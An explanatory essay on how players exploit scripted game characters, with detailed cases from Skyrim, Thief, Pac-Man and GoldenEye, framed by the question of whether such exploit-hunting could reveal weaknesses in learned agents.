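# What decades of game AI exploits show about brittle agents

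## How game characters and learned agents see, move and decide

A game AI exploit is a repeatable way to make a computer-controlled character fail using only moves that the game's rules or software allow. Players have been finding such exploits for more than forty years. They stand where a guard cannot see them, trap it behind furniture, or trigger a reaction that leaves it idle while they rob the building. Most of these characters are scripted, meaning that programmers wrote their behaviour as rules. Learned agents, a newer kind of program, get their behaviour from training on data or experience instead. They now play games, control robots and operate computers, and they too fail in odd, repeatable ways, some of which look a lot like the older exploits. Whether the resemblance goes any deeper is an open question. If it does, the habits of people who hunt for exploits in games might help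 developers find the weaknesses of learned agents before someone else does.

Game characters and learned agents both run a loop, often many times a second, in which they take in information, decide what to do, and act. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, whether a programmer wrote that rule or training produced it.

### One guard, one cycle

In a stealth game, the player has to slip past enemies unnoticed, such as a guard standing in a courtyard while the player creeps along the wall. On each pass through its loop, the game must decide whether the guard detects the player. Sommeregger (2013), in *How to build a robust and reusable AI Sensory System*, sensibly orders the tests from least to most computation: distance, then angle, then obstacles.

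The distance test checks whether the player is within a maximum range. The angle test checks whether the player is inside the vision cone, a wedge of space in front of the guard. The game computes the angle $\theta$ between the direction the guard is facing, $f$, and the direction from the guard to the player, $d$, using $\cos\theta = f \cdot d / (|f||d|)$. The player is inside the cone if $\theta$ is smaller than half the field of view. Suppose the guard faces east with a 90-degree field of view. A player four metres east and three metres north is about 37 degrees off centre, which is within the 45-degree limit. A player three metres east and four metres north is equally far away but about 53 degrees off centre, so the guard does not react.

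The last test is for line of sight. The game casts a ray, an invisible straight line, from the guard towards the player. If the ray hits something on the way, the guard ignores the player, according to Khatib's *Examining the Essential Building Blocks of Stealth Play* (2014).

A game character's senses come down to a handful of numbers. Epic Games' *AI Perception in Unreal Engine*, part of the manual for a widely used game-building toolkit, lists the settings a designer can change: a sight radius, a separate radius at which a character loses a target it has already seen, the half-angle of vision, a hearing range, and the time after which a character forgets a sighting (zero means never). Big productions add refinements. According to GMTK's *School of Stealth*, an episode from a video series on game design, the guards in Splinter Cell: Blacklist have a cone of vision, a wider box for peripheral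 vision and a small zone behind the back. The game casts rays to eight points on the player's body, and the guard notices the player only if enough of them are in view. Even then, in most stealth games the guard reacts fully only once a hidden meter has filled, which takes longer if the player is distant or in the dark.

Hearing is cruder. Each noise has a set travelling distance, and in the scheme Khatib describes, a guard hears it if it reaches a radius around his body. A circle of sound would pass through walls, so many games send the noise along the route a character would have to walk. The shooter Wolfenstein 3D (1992) used a method that needed less computation, which Sanglard describes in *How Enemies Think, and How Sound Works*. The game keeps a table of which rooms connect through open doors. A gunshot marks every room connected to the player's, and a guard hears it if his room is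 marked. Guards on tiles that the level designer flagged for an ambush ignore the noise.

The character then decides what to do, and the standard tool for this is the finite state machine. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin define it as a set of states joined by transitions that are triggered by changes in the world. The courtyard guard might have three states that largely determine its actions. It patrols when calm, walks to the noise when searching and shoots when attacking. A glimpse or a noise moves it from calm to searching, and a full sighting moves it to attacking. If the player breaks line of sight for long enough, the guard goes back to searching around the last known position. When a timer runs out, it returns to its patrol as if nothing had happened.

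To carry out "walk to the noise", the guard needs a map that a program can search. The simplest is a grid of squares, each either walkable or not. Another option is a set of waypoints, which are spots that a designer marks by hand. Patrolling enemies in Wolfenstein 3D walk until they reach a tile that turns them, and Sanglard notes that the designers gave the dogs in the first level a figure-eight of such tiles so that they would seem to run about excitedly. Many later games use a navigation mesh, which covers the walkable floor with convex polygons. A guard can walk in a straight line between any two points in a convex polygon, so the only hard part is choosing the sequence of polygons. The usual method is a search called A* (pronounced "A star"), which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining.

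Orkin's *Three States and a Plan* (2006) names state machines and A* as the two techniques that game developers would list first. His own game, the shooter F.E.A.R., differed by letting soldiers search for a sequence of actions as well as a route. If the player holds a door shut, a soldier tries the handle, fails, replans and kicks the door. If that fails too, he dives through the window. A guard with fixed transitions and no rule for jammed doors would have stayed outside.

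Much of a guard's eyesight is faked. The game already holds the player's exact coordinates, and Sommeregger points out that a programmer could let every guard look them up, as many games do. Khatib writes that opponents outside the stealth genre tend to know the complete state of the game at all times. Smoke and darkness do not hide anything from the engine either, and Thompson writes in *The Sensory Systems of Guards in the Game* that developers have to pretend these affect a guard's vision.

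Doom (1993) mixes the two approaches, and its enemy code is public in Debian's *p_enemy.c*. A calm monster needs a clear line of sight to see the player, and it ignores a player behind it unless they are close enough to hit. Game Developer's *The AI of DOOM (1993)* adds that its sight has no maximum range. Once the monster gives chase, the code compares its coordinates with the player's actual ones and picks one of eight compass directions to close the gap, without checking whether the monster can see the player. It checks again only when the monster is about to attack. A player behind a pillar is therefore safe from fireballs, but in a single-player game hiding alone never ends the chase. The monster also doesn't search for a route. If the direct way is blocked, it tries other directions and turns back only as a last resort, so it can keep bumping along a wall that A* would have led it around.

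Designers give guards some of their weaknesses on purpose. Wagner (2017), in *Game Design Deep Dive*, explains that his team gave all the guards in Shadow Tactics the same vision cone size, turning angles and speed, at every difficulty level, so that players could rely on them. Blacklist halves the hearing of guards who are off screen, because players find it unfair when someone they cannot see hears them. Such weaknesses are not evidence that scripted characters are brittle, since the studio could often have made a guard sharper by deleting code. Exploits of gaps that the designers did not intend are better evidence, but it is not always obvious from the outside whether a gap was intended.

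### A learned agent at the same post

Now suppose the studio drops the rules and puts a learned agent in the courtyard. The cycle begins with an observation. This might be a list of game variables, such as positions, health and ammunition, or the screen's pixels, given as thousands of unlabeled brightness values. An agent built on a language model might receive text, such as a written description of the courtyard.

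The observation goes into a policy network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and combines the results, and the last layer gives each available action a probability, such as 0.1 for turning left, 0.7 for stepping forward and 0.2 for firing. The program either takes the most likely action or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The world then changes, and the process repeats with a new observation.

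A learned guard has no vision cone, no state named "searching", and no navigation mesh unless the developers supply one. If the agent has learned something equivalent, it is spread across the weights, so nobody can point to the line of code that defines it. Many learned agents carry memory from step to step, either as a set of internal numbers or as a running transcript. This memory serves some of the same purposes as the scripted guard's state, but no programmer chose its possible values.

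The weights often come from reinforcement learning. The agent acts, mostly at random at first, and receives a numerical reward, such as +1 for catching the intruder and −1 for letting him escape. Training then adjusts the weights so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more likely. It usually aims to increase a discounted sum, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent how to catch intruders, and it learns nothing directly about situations that never come up in training.

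In games with an opponent, developers often train an agent through self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself. This provides endless practice at roughly the right level, but the agent mainly encounters the kind of play that it and its earlier versions produce. Other agents learn by imitating human examples, and language models learn to predict text before any reinforcement learning.

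In most systems this learning stops before release. The resulting policy is fixed, meaning it does not change during use, so a trick that worked yesterday should work today. There are exceptions, since an agent that draws its actions at random may fall for a trick only some of the time, an agent with memory can behave differently later in the same session, and developers release new versions. Still, this is the strongest similarity between learned agents and scripted characters. A scripted guard does not learn from being robbed either, so a player can keep robbing it until the studio issues a patch.

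### Four classes of failure

Players' tricks against scripted characters fall into three broad classes, according to which part of the cycle they attack.

A perception exploit hides something from an agent or makes it misread what it observes. An invented example: the guard's ray always aims at the player's head, so a player who ducks behind a low crate can steal the keys from the guard's belt. (Skyrim's players got a similar result by putting buckets over shopkeepers' heads.)

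A pathing exploit blocks, traps or misdirects an agent. For example, if the navigation mesh does not cover tabletops, a player can climb onto a table and shoot arrows at a guard that runs back and forth below, unable to find a route to the player.

In state manipulation, a player pushes an agent's internal mode, counter, memory or target to a value that helps them. For example, if a guard returns to calm whenever it crosses a courtyard gate, a player can lure it through the gate after each attack, then attack again while it is calm.

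Learned agents need a fourth class, unfamiliar-situation failure, which is bad behaviour in a situation that training hardly covered. A learned guard trained only in dry courtyards might walk into the moat the first time a level has one. Scripted characters also meet situations their programmers never thought of, but a written rule still applies, and someone with the code can trace the mistake to it. No one decided what the learned guard should do at the moat. Its weights still produce some action there, but training did little or nothing to make that action a good one.

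The fourth class describes a cause and the other three describe a method, so a single incident can belong to two classes. If a learned guard ignores a crawling intruder, its input may not show a crawling body distinctly, or the input may be fine but the guard never encountered crawling in training. A video of the incident would look the same in both cases. The distinction matters even more because some researchers train adversarial policies, which are opponents whose only purpose is to make one particular agent lose. A win by such an opponent does not by itself identify the cause.

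A scripted guard and a learned agent can appear to fall for the same trick for different reasons, so it is worth checking what input each had before comparing their failures. This applies to every comparison that follows. When a player blinds a scripted guard, the player's true position is still in the game's memory, and the guard fails because a programmer wrote a test that withholds it. An agent that works from pixels has no access to that record, so it has to remember or infer whatever the image does not contain. An agent that receives the player's coordinates as variables can still locate a player behind a crate, unless the developers filter those coordinates.

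### What each kind of evidence can establish

Source code and developers' own accounts are the best evidence of how agents work. Anyone who reads Doom's chase routine can see exactly why a pillar stops the fireball but not the monster. However, readers can't tell from code alone whether players ever noticed, and most studios do not publish their code.

Players' records, such as videos, forum posts and route notes for speedruns (attempts to finish a game as fast as possible), can establish that someone discovered a trick and could repeat it. Players' explanations of the tricks are often guesswork, though sometimes very good guesswork. The records also leave out most failed attempts. A player who reloads a save state (a stored copy of the program's entire condition) hundreds of times and finds nothing seldom writes it up, so it is hard to learn from these sources how rare exploits are or how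 much effort it takes to find one.

Finding the cause of a failure calls for a controlled experiment. Researchers can hide part of an agent's observation or swap its opponent, keep everything else the same, and count the failures over many runs. This can distinguish between the two explanations of the crawling intruder, which footage alone cannot do. Such experiments usually cover only a small simulated world or a single program, so further experiments are needed to learn whether the result applies to other agents.

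Reports from public use describe people trying to exploit a deployed system for money, reputation or mischief, often in ways that laboratory researchers would not think of. These reports are good evidence of what motivated people will do, but much weaker evidence of how often it works, because there is no comparison group, the developer may change the system partway through, and news of a success spreads much further than news of a failed attempt.

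## What code and design records show about scripted characters

In Skyrim, a fantasy role-playing game that Bethesda released in 2011, a player can put a bucket over a shopkeeper's head and then empty the shelves without the shopkeeper reacting. The game's detection rules suggest that this works because the bucket blocks the shopkeeper's view. Footage alone couldn't establish this, because the shopkeeper might also do nothing if the bucket jammed its state machine or if shopkeepers had no rule for theft at close quarters.

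### The bucket

UESP's *Category:Detection*, an entry in a reference wiki for people who modify Bethesda's games, sets out the arithmetic. To work out whether one character detects another, the game adds up five terms:

$$D = B + aS + aV + aK + (K - T)$$

$B$ is a fixed base value. $S$ is the sound factor, which combines the noise of the target's movement (more in heavy armour, none when standing still) with the noise of any weapon in use. $V$ is the visual factor, a product of the light level, the target's movement and a few other multipliers. $K$ is the skill of the character doing the detecting, and $T$ is the skill of the target. The factor $a$ shrinks the middle three terms with distance:

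$$a = \left(\frac{d_{\max} - d}{d_{\max}}\right)^{p}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two characters, $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance at which detection works, and $p$ is a setting that controls how steeply detection falls off.

Line of sight enters the sum twice. Without it, $V$ is zero, and the game also multiplies $S$ by 0.3. If $D$ rises above zero, a hostile character becomes alert. UESP gives no values for most of the other settings, so the numbers below are invented. They put a thief at a distance where $a$ is 0.8, with a sound factor of 10, a visual factor of 40 and a skill of 25, against a shopkeeper with a skill of 20. (UESP's formulas include the distance factor in the subtotals and again in the total. The example applies it once.)

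| Term | Bare head | Bucket on head |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −30 | −30 |
| Sound | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Vision | 40 × 0.8 = 32 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper's skill | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 16 |
| Difference in skill | 20 − 25 = −5 | −5 |
| Detection value | 21 | −16.6 |

The shopkeeper detects the thief in the first case but not in the second. Most of the drop comes from the visual term, but the bucket also muffles the thief's footsteps far more than a real bucket would. The 0.3 multiplier makes sense for a wall, but the formula doesn't distinguish between walls and buckets. With these numbers, the thief could stand right in front of the shopkeeper, where $a$ is 1, and still score only −12. From the original distance, the thief would have to make nearly eight times as much noise to attract attention.

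So the bucket is a perception exploit, and the rule that it defeats contains no mistake in the ordinary sense. Solid objects ought to block sight. PC Gamer's *Tragic* puts the trick down to two systems meeting, one that lets players pick up and place physical objects and one that tests line of sight as the world changes. Each does its job. What nobody allowed for was an object that a player could hang on the observer. (US Marines once got past a learned detector by hiding under a cardboard box, though the cause need not be the same.)

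Bethesda did not plan the bucket trick. In FRVR's *The Elder Scrolls V* (2025), the designer Bruce Nesmith calls it "completely an accident" and doubts that anyone at the studio tried putting a bucket on a character during development. By his account, it emerged only when the game came out. Todd Howard, who directed the game, seems to remember it differently. In FandomWire's retelling of his remarks to The Guardian, somebody found the trick during testing and the team then debated whether to fix it. Howard names blocked line of sight as the cause. The date of the discovery remains uncertain because Nesmith was recalling events from fourteen years earlier and FandomWire's version is second-hand.

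The same rules let a player make characters forget an attack. UESP lists four states: normal, alert, combat and lost, in which the character searches for a target that has disappeared. Being hit by an arrow moves a character from normal to alert. If the archer then stays hidden for long enough, the detection value stays below zero, a counter called stealth points climbs back to 100, and the character returns to normal while still wounded. One of the stock lines for a searching character is "Hmm. Maybe I'm just hearing things." This is state manipulation, but Bethesda presumably wanted characters to calm down eventually, because the game would be hard to play if they never did.

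Much of what outsiders know about such rules comes from fans. On the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Category talk:Detection* (2009), a discussion page about Skyrim's predecessor, one contributor reports recovering the complete detection formula from a disassembly, a translation of the program's machine code into readable instructions. Others ran experiments. One measured the characters' field of view at 95 degrees to either side. Another found that a dead character keeps the detection level it had at the moment of death, so a script that checks whether the victim has noticed the player can return true even after the victim has died. The formula alone would not have revealed this, because the fault lies in when the game stops updating the result.

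### Thief's guards

In Thief: The Dark Project (1998), the player is a burglar in a half-medieval city. Thompson credits the game with setting the standard for nearly every later stealth game. Tom Leonard, who programmed it, described its guards' senses in a 2003 article that Sommeregger summarises.

A guard in Thief has several view cones, each handling a different part of its vision, and a ray test for obstacles. It can also hear, and footsteps are louder on metal or tile than on carpet. Guards react to the player, bloodstains, opened doors and bodies, and according to GMTK, they can also learn about the player from other guards.

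For each object or place that has attracted a guard's attention, the game stores a record that Leonard calls a sense link, which rates the guard's awareness as low, medium or high. Sight and hearing deliver their results in regular pulses. The first pulse creates the link, a stronger one raises the awareness, and a weaker one lets it decline until the link expires. If the burglar strays into torchlight for a moment, the guard's awareness rises to low. If the burglar then steps back into the dark, the next pulses are weaker and the link eventually expires, but if the burglar keeps coming, awareness climbs to medium and then to high. The designers who wrote the guards' reactions saw only these levels, so they did not need to understand the calculation behind them.

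Gradual awareness removes one easy exploit. Sommeregger notes that with all-or-nothing tests, players learn where the edges of the vision cone are and take advantage of the character's total blindness just beyond its range.

The designers kept other simplifications for the player's sake. A real guard would see someone crouching in a shadow straight ahead, but a game about hiding in shadows needs guards who often don't. Leonard wanted the senses to use little computation and to be only as sophisticated as an entertaining, robust game required. A separate article on Thief's AI, which Sommeregger also draws on, recommends saving computation by letting a guard who has already spotted the player ignore footsteps.

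Players of Thief still could not tell when they were hidden. Paul Neurath, who founded the game's developer, recalled in an interview reported by Game Developer that players got confused signals from the guards. The stealth system was not working properly even after a year and a half of development. The team realized it had to show players how visible they were, so it added an on-screen gem that glows brighter as the burglar becomes easier to see.

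The gem let players read the game's rule for visibility, but the rule wasn't realistic. Young, in *AI Follies*, describes crouching in a dark doorway with a brightly lit room behind him. The guard in front of him should have seen a black outline but didn't notice him. The game probably based visibility on how much light fell on the burglar and ignored what was behind him. Young writes that players eventually learned to trust the gem over their common sense. The doorway is a perception exploit, like the bucket, but it is harder to say whether it was an accident. The studio certainly meant darkness to hide people, but it may or may not have thought about doorways with a bright room behind them.

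### Pac-Man's ghosts

Pac-Man (1980) gives its ghosts Pac-Man's position at all times instead of simulating senses, so players can't beat them by hiding. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) is the best account of how players do beat them. Pittman based it on a disassembly of the original game and checked it against extensive play.

Pac-Man's screen is a grid of tiles, 28 across and 36 down, and the ghosts' movement code uses only whole-tile positions. Ghosts always head for a target tile unless an energizer (one of the four large dots) has frightened them. On the first level, they start with seven seconds in scatter mode, when each ghost's target is a fixed spot beyond its own corner of the maze. They then spend twenty seconds in chase mode, when each ghost has its own rule for choosing a target. The modes alternate until the fourth scatter period ends, after which the ghosts stay in chase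 mode.

| Ghost | Target tile in chase mode |
|---|---|
| Blinky | Pac-Man's tile |
| Pinky | Four tiles ahead of Pac-Man |
| Inky | The end of a line drawn from Blinky to the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, then extended to twice its length |
| Clyde | Pac-Man's tile if it is at least eight tiles away, otherwise the target beyond Clyde's own corner |

When a ghost enters a tile, it picks the exit it will take from the next tile, without searching for a full route to its target. It cannot turn back the way it came. If more than one exit remains, the code measures the straight-line distance to the target from the tile just beyond each exit and chooses the shortest, breaking ties in the order up, left, down, right. A ghost can therefore choose a turn that brings it closer to the target at first but puts it on a longer route.

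Pinky is the easiest ghost to steer, because the player controls where its target goes. In one example, Pac-Man is in column 10 of a corridor, running left, with Pinky four tiles behind in column 14. Pinky looks ahead to column 13, where a side passage leads up. The target is four tiles in front of Pac-Man, in column 6. Going left would put Pinky 6 tiles from the target and going up about 7.1, so Pinky keeps following. If the player turns Pac-Man to face right just before Pinky enters column 14, the target moves to column 14. Going left would put Pinky 2 tiles from the target and going up about 1.4, so Pinky goes up. The player can then turn Pac-Man left again and carry on.

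Players called this head faking, and they did it by shaking the joystick back and forth. Pittman found that the shaking was unnecessary and that one well-timed reversal is enough. The players had a trick that worked and a slightly wrong idea of why, which is about what one would expect from people who could see only the screen. The trick counts as state manipulation, since it works by moving Pinky's target, even though on screen it looks like a pathing exploit. (Speedrunners of the shooter GoldenEye turn a guard's reactions to their own use in a similar way when they lure it into opening a door.)

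Pinky's targeting also contains an error. When Pac-Man faces up, the target should be four tiles above him, but it is also four tiles to the left. The cause is an arithmetic overflow, which happens when a result doesn't fit in the space set aside for it. Inky's calculation has the same fault, so the tile that should be two above Pac-Man is also two to the left. Inky's rule then doubles the line to that tile, which puts the final target four tiles too far left. By facing up, a player moves both targets to tiles the designers did not intend. This is another case of state manipulation, though it helps the player less than the head fake does.

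Players can also exploit the way ghosts move through the maze. In two zones, ghosts cannot turn upwards while they are chasing or scattering, so Pac-Man can enter four passages from below where they cannot follow. Ghosts can still come down those passages from the other end, and frightened ghosts ignore the restriction. The tunnel that connects the two sides of the screen cuts a ghost's speed nearly in half but does not slow Pac-Man. While Pac-Man stays in certain spots, the ghost Clyde repeats a loop until something else changes. It approaches to within eight tiles, switches to its corner target, leaves, then switches back and approaches again.

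The most elaborate exploit concerns the pen in the middle of the maze, where ghosts wait at the start and return after Pac-Man eats them. Normally the game releases them according to how many dots Pac-Man has eaten, with a separate count for each ghost. After the player loses a life, it switches to one shared counter. Pinky leaves when the shared counter reaches 7, and Inky leaves at 17. If Clyde is still in the pen at 32, the game turns the shared counter off and goes back to the separate ones. The game also releases the next ghost if Pac-Man goes four seconds without eating a dot (three from the fifth level on).

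To trap three ghosts in the pen, the player first loses a life, then stops eating before the shared counter reaches 32 and waits for the timer to release Clyde. The player then eats until the count has passed 32. The counter keeps running because Clyde is outside the pen when it reaches that number. The player then eats an energizer and catches all the ghosts. Blinky comes straight back out, but the other three stay in the pen because each is released when the counter equals 7, 17 or 32, and it has already passed those numbers. Only the timer can release them, and it resets with every dot. On the first level, a player who spaced out the remaining dots perfectly could in principle keep them there for about fourteen minutes.

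The designers added the timer because they had foreseen a simpler version of the trick, in which Pac-Man would stop eating and the ghosts would stay in the pen forever. But the timer is also the only thing that can get Clyde out early, so the exploit would not work without it.

Pittman describes another famous oddity, which comes from the game's collision detection rather than the ghosts' behavior. Very occasionally, Pac-Man passes straight through a ghost. The game registers a collision only when both occupy the same tile, and that never happens if they swap tiles in the same sixtieth of a second.

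Most high scorers relied on memorised routes through the maze, called patterns, a more basic method than any of these tricks. They could replay a whole pattern turn for turn because the game resets its random number generator to the same starting value at every new level and after every lost life. Even frightened ghosts, which choose their turns pseudo-randomly, make the same turns again if the player does.

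### Characters that are meant to lose

Studios build most of these characters to lose, which makes it hard to draw lessons from their defeats. Sommeregger writes that game AI should not exceed human skill, because the player needs a chance to win. Rabin, in *The Illusion of Intelligence*, calls the intelligence that developers manage to program "painfully brittle" and suggests they might do better to work directly on the illusion.

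Blendo Games' *Skin Deep* (2025), a developer's account of the enemies in a stealth game set on a spaceship, describes another deliberate gap like those in Shadow Tactics and Blacklist. An idle enemy has a generous blind spot so that players can sneak up from the side. The blind spot shrinks in combat because the studio wanted to reward players for keeping the ship calm and to make escape harder once they had failed.

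Scripted characters also run on limited computing power. According to PC Gamer's *Skyrim's 'treasure fox' myth has been explained*, Skyrim has several grades of pathfinding. The best uses the full navigation mesh and checks distances and lines of sight, while a character walking a trade route on the far side of the world gets a version that takes much less computation. Pac-Man's programmers had far less computing power to work with. We may learn little about an agent built to withstand attack, with more computing power, by finding a weak spot in a shopkeeper that was never meant to withstand one.

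This objection rules out much of the evidence. Developers wrote the rules that stop ghosts from turning upward in certain places and send Clyde away when it gets close to Pac-Man, so players who exploit these rules are playing the game as built. Studios know about other faults and decide to leave them in the game. Nesmith says in 80 Level's *Skyrim lead designer admits Bethesda can't ship a bug-free game* that developers know about nearly everything that is broken in a game when they release it, with an occasional nasty surprise. These known faults show how the studio chose to spend its time, but they are weak evidence of what it couldn't foresee.

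A wish to let the player win cannot explain the dot-counter exploit in Pac-Man, because the exploit defeats a timer that the designers wrote to keep the ghosts from staying in the pen. There is also no sign that anyone wanted Pinky to aim correctly in three directions and wrongly in the fourth. Skin Deep had an unplanned gap next to its planned one. Enemies could miss a player directly in front of them, and Blendo Games had to add a half-circle of vision that always points forward. If Nesmith's memory is right, nobody at Bethesda even tried the bucket trick.

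The budget half of the objection is harder to answer. With more time and testers, the developers might have caught the Pac-Man faults, each of which is in a few lines of code. It's less obvious that more money would have helped Bethesda catch the bucket exploit in Skyrim, which was already an expensive game from an experienced studio. The exploit arose from the number of things a player can pick up and the number of places to put them. Testers can check each rule and still miss a combination that looks too silly to try. However, Bethesda had no attackers to defend against, and it would have paid people to look for such combinations if shoplifting in the game had cost it real money.

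The unforeseen cases therefore support a fairly narrow conclusion. People who wrote every rule of a character's behaviour, and could reread those rules at any time, still did not anticipate how they would combine. That should worry anyone whose agent has no readable rules. The cases do not show how many such gaps a more carefully hardened agent would have.

Computer opponents that stand in for a human player would make a fairer comparison than shopkeepers and ghosts. An essay on Game Developer argues that most game characters should act in ways players can understand, but exempts these stand-ins because explaining themselves could make them worse substitutes. A human StarCraft player's reasons are not always obvious either. These opponents still have to be fun, but they do not have to signal their next move, so the objection is weaker in their case.

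### Faults that cost more to fix than to keep

Some of these faults look easy to repair. The separate dot counters release a ghost when the count reaches or exceeds its limit, but the shared counter checks only for the exact numbers. Changing "exactly 7" to "at least 7", and likewise for the others, would presumably have released all the ghosts from the pen. The programmer Don Hodges published a fix for Pinky's overflow along with his analysis of the code. The fix would change Pinky's movements, though, and spoil many patterns that players have memorised.

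The Escapist considers two fixes for the bucket exploit, in which a thief blocks a shopkeeper's view with a bucket, and rejects both. If characters treated the touch of an object as an attack, guards would come after the player every time something fell off a table. If characters could see through objects, nobody could hide behind a barrel. Sneaking depends on the same rule that lets the thief rob the shop, which is that characters can't see through objects, so removing that rule would harm the game more than the exploit does.

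A gentler fix than these two would be for the game to ignore any loose object within a few centimetres of a character's eyes, so that a bucket over the head would no longer block its sight but a barrel in front of it still would. A character could also detect that its view is blocked and remove the bucket. But each of these is a new rule that someone has to write, animate and test against everything else in the game, and players would soon look for an object that sits just outside the limit. In a single-player game, where the victim is a simulated shopkeeper, it's understandable that a studio would leave the exploit in.

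Fixing the doorway problem in Thief would have a similar drawback. To detect an outline against a bright room, the game would have to check what lies behind the burglar from each guard's position, which takes more computation. The burglar could then be obvious to one guard and invisible to another. The gem, a single light on the screen, could not show both, so players would again be confused about whether they were visible.

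Widening a guard's vision also creates problems. A designer writing for Game Developer explains that enemies look stupid when a player can crouch ten feet away in plain view, and that larger view cones made this less of a problem. But cones that were too large affected difficulty, level design and map size, so the team took some time to find a compromise. Nesmith describes a similar trade-off in GamesRadar+'s *Skyrim lead admits "Bethesda games could have a higher degree of polish"*. He says a character that ran on the spot against a wall for a while became acceptable because the player could do seventeen things with that character.

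In Starfield, Bethesda's later space game, players can still put a bucket on someone's head, but FRVR and PC Gamer both report that this no longer helps them sneak. Neither explains why, so the studio may have fixed the fault on purpose or removed it by accident while changing something else. PC Gamer's writer regretted the loss, having seen the trick as evidence that everything in Skyrim obeyed a single set of rules.

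## What speedrunners' records show about finding exploits

Speedrunners have been looking for ways to exploit GoldenEye's guards for more than twenty years, a serious effort that Skyrim's shopkeepers never faced. In the Any% category, they may use anything the program allows, including glitches. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) describes how speedrunners search for glitches and share them with their community. In a student research paper on one such community, Escobar Lamanna (2019) remarks that it could bring large groups together for time-consuming work that earned them no measurable money or status. Speedrunners' records are the best available account of what happens when determined people search one program for years.

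### How players search

According to *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024), glitch hunters take a game apart to see how it works, try to recreate odd events that someone has reported, or repeat an action many times in case something goes wrong. They seldom use fuzzing, in which software testers often feed a program large amounts of random input and watch for crashes. The glitch hunters' methods can be slow. Players of The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier before someone did it by accident, and it took more years for anyone to do it again.

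Players search most thoroughly for exploits when making tool-assisted speedruns. They run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates a console, and choose the button presses for each frame, a single update of the game that lasts a small fraction of a second. If a choice turns out badly, they reload a save state and try something else. A memory viewer shows them the numbers the game is storing, such as a character's position. The finished run is a file of button presses that anyone with the same emulator, settings and copy of the game can replay.

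TASVideos, a site that publishes these runs, has one by Wyster and Scaredsim that covers twenty levels of GoldenEye 007, a 1997 shooter for the Nintendo 64, in 30 minutes and 42 seconds. Its rerecord count, which is roughly the number of times the players went back and replaced some of their input, is 400,000, or about 217 for every second of play. Wyster said the total was rounded up by less than 1,000 and left out several thousand from work in separate files. The run beat the earlier tool-assisted times by a total of 94 seconds, so the players made an average of more than 4,000 rerecords for each second saved. Much of that effort must have gone into polishing movement, so the count doesn't measure how hard it is to find an exploit.

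Several of the run's tricks rely on how the guards react. On one level, the player shoots through the window of a hut to draw out the guard who carries a key. On another, the player destroys a screen during the opening scene, and the guards who come to investigate open a roller door. The players had also believed that using the aiming crosshair for a single frame did not slow Bond down, but the stored values in the memory viewer showed that it did.

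Speedrunners can find some exploits without tools. *Submission #5464* (FitterSpace, 2017) presents a run of the later Wii version of GoldenEye that lasts an hour and 41 minutes and used 61,307 rerecords, or about ten per second of play. Its most useful new movement glitch, which lets Bond hover, came from fooling around with the sprint and reload buttons on a staircase. FitterSpace also runs close past enemies so that they try to punch Bond, because the punches miss and enemies don't shoot while punching. Any player could discover this kind of state manipulation by accident.

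The results go into shared wikis. The Elite Wiki's *Miscellaneous Facts* credits many of its entries on GoldenEye to forum posts by named players. One entry records that the game treats a certain table as a door, so a player can lure a guard to open it. Others give odds such as 55 in 256, which somebody presumably read from the program's code, since timing the game wouldn't give such an exact figure. According to Game Developer, the modder Mitchell Kleiman built an editor that shows the guards' behaviours as blocks users can rearrange.

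### The decoder door

In GoldenEye's Facility level, a scientist gives the player a decoder for a locked door. The player would not need the decoder if they could get a guard to open the door while chasing Bond towards it. The Elite Wiki's *Facility Decoder Door Lure* reproduces a forum post in which a player called Whiteted explains how one guard might do this.

The player first shoots the guard in the shoulder, which has a 1 in 3 chance of setting off an injury animation that lasts 1.83 seconds. The animation gives the player time to reach a spot just left of the door. The guard then takes about 0.3 seconds to straighten up and runs towards Bond.

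GoldenEye's guards find their way along linked waypoints, which the developers called pads. Whiteted numbers the points on this guard's route from 0 to 4, where 4 is the place where Bond stood when the guard set off. The guard aims for the next point, but if he notices a clear path to a later one he heads there instead. A short ramp leads up to the door, and the game treats its sides as thin walls, so the guard has no clear path to point 4 at first. He runs almost to point 1, notices point 2, swings out a little, then notices point 3 and heads for that. (The injury often pushes him back far enough that he starts with point 0, behind him, which can cost up to 0.8 seconds.)

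At point 3 the ramp's edge is between him and Bond's old position. To get around it, the game uses three things:

- The movement corridor is a pair of lines from the guard's left and right sides towards his target, spreading slightly.
- The barrier is whatever the corridor hits. The ramp's edge consists of two separate pieces, so the barrier can be one piece or both.
- The two dodge points are places to the left and right of the barrier, which the game calculates so that the guard just clears it.

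For seven frames, the guard looks for a clear route from his position to a dodge point and from there to point 4. The path to the dodge point is generally clear, but the path from there to point 4 is never clear on either side, so he spins and drifts back from the ramp.

After the seven frames, the guard no longer needs a clear path on to point 4, only one to the dodge point. He always tries the left dodge point first, so the lure fails if he can reach it.

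The trick works by making the game miscalculate the left dodge point. The guard must have drifted just far enough that the left line of his corridor misses the lower piece of the ramp's edge while the right line still hits the upper piece. The game then counts only the upper piece as the barrier and places the left dodge point to avoid it, but the lower piece blocks the guard's way there. He therefore takes the right dodge point, and has a 3 in 10 chance of opening the door within the next three frames, before his immediate target moves on.

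The chance of getting both the animation and the door is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{3}{10} = \frac{1}{10}$$

This figure also comes from Whiteted, but it leaves out the guard's preference for dodging left. The real odds are lower, because the corridor also has to line up on the right frame. That depends on lag, or how slowly the console draws each frame. Whiteted contrasts a tool-assisted run at 30 frames per second, which is too smooth for the trick, with another at 20. If the seven frames are drawn frames, they last about 0.23 seconds at 30 frames per second and 0.35 at 20, so the slower run would give the guard more time to drift.

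According to the wiki, the lure is theoretical. Whiteted thought it should still be possible on a console if a player could keep the lag stable and fairly low.

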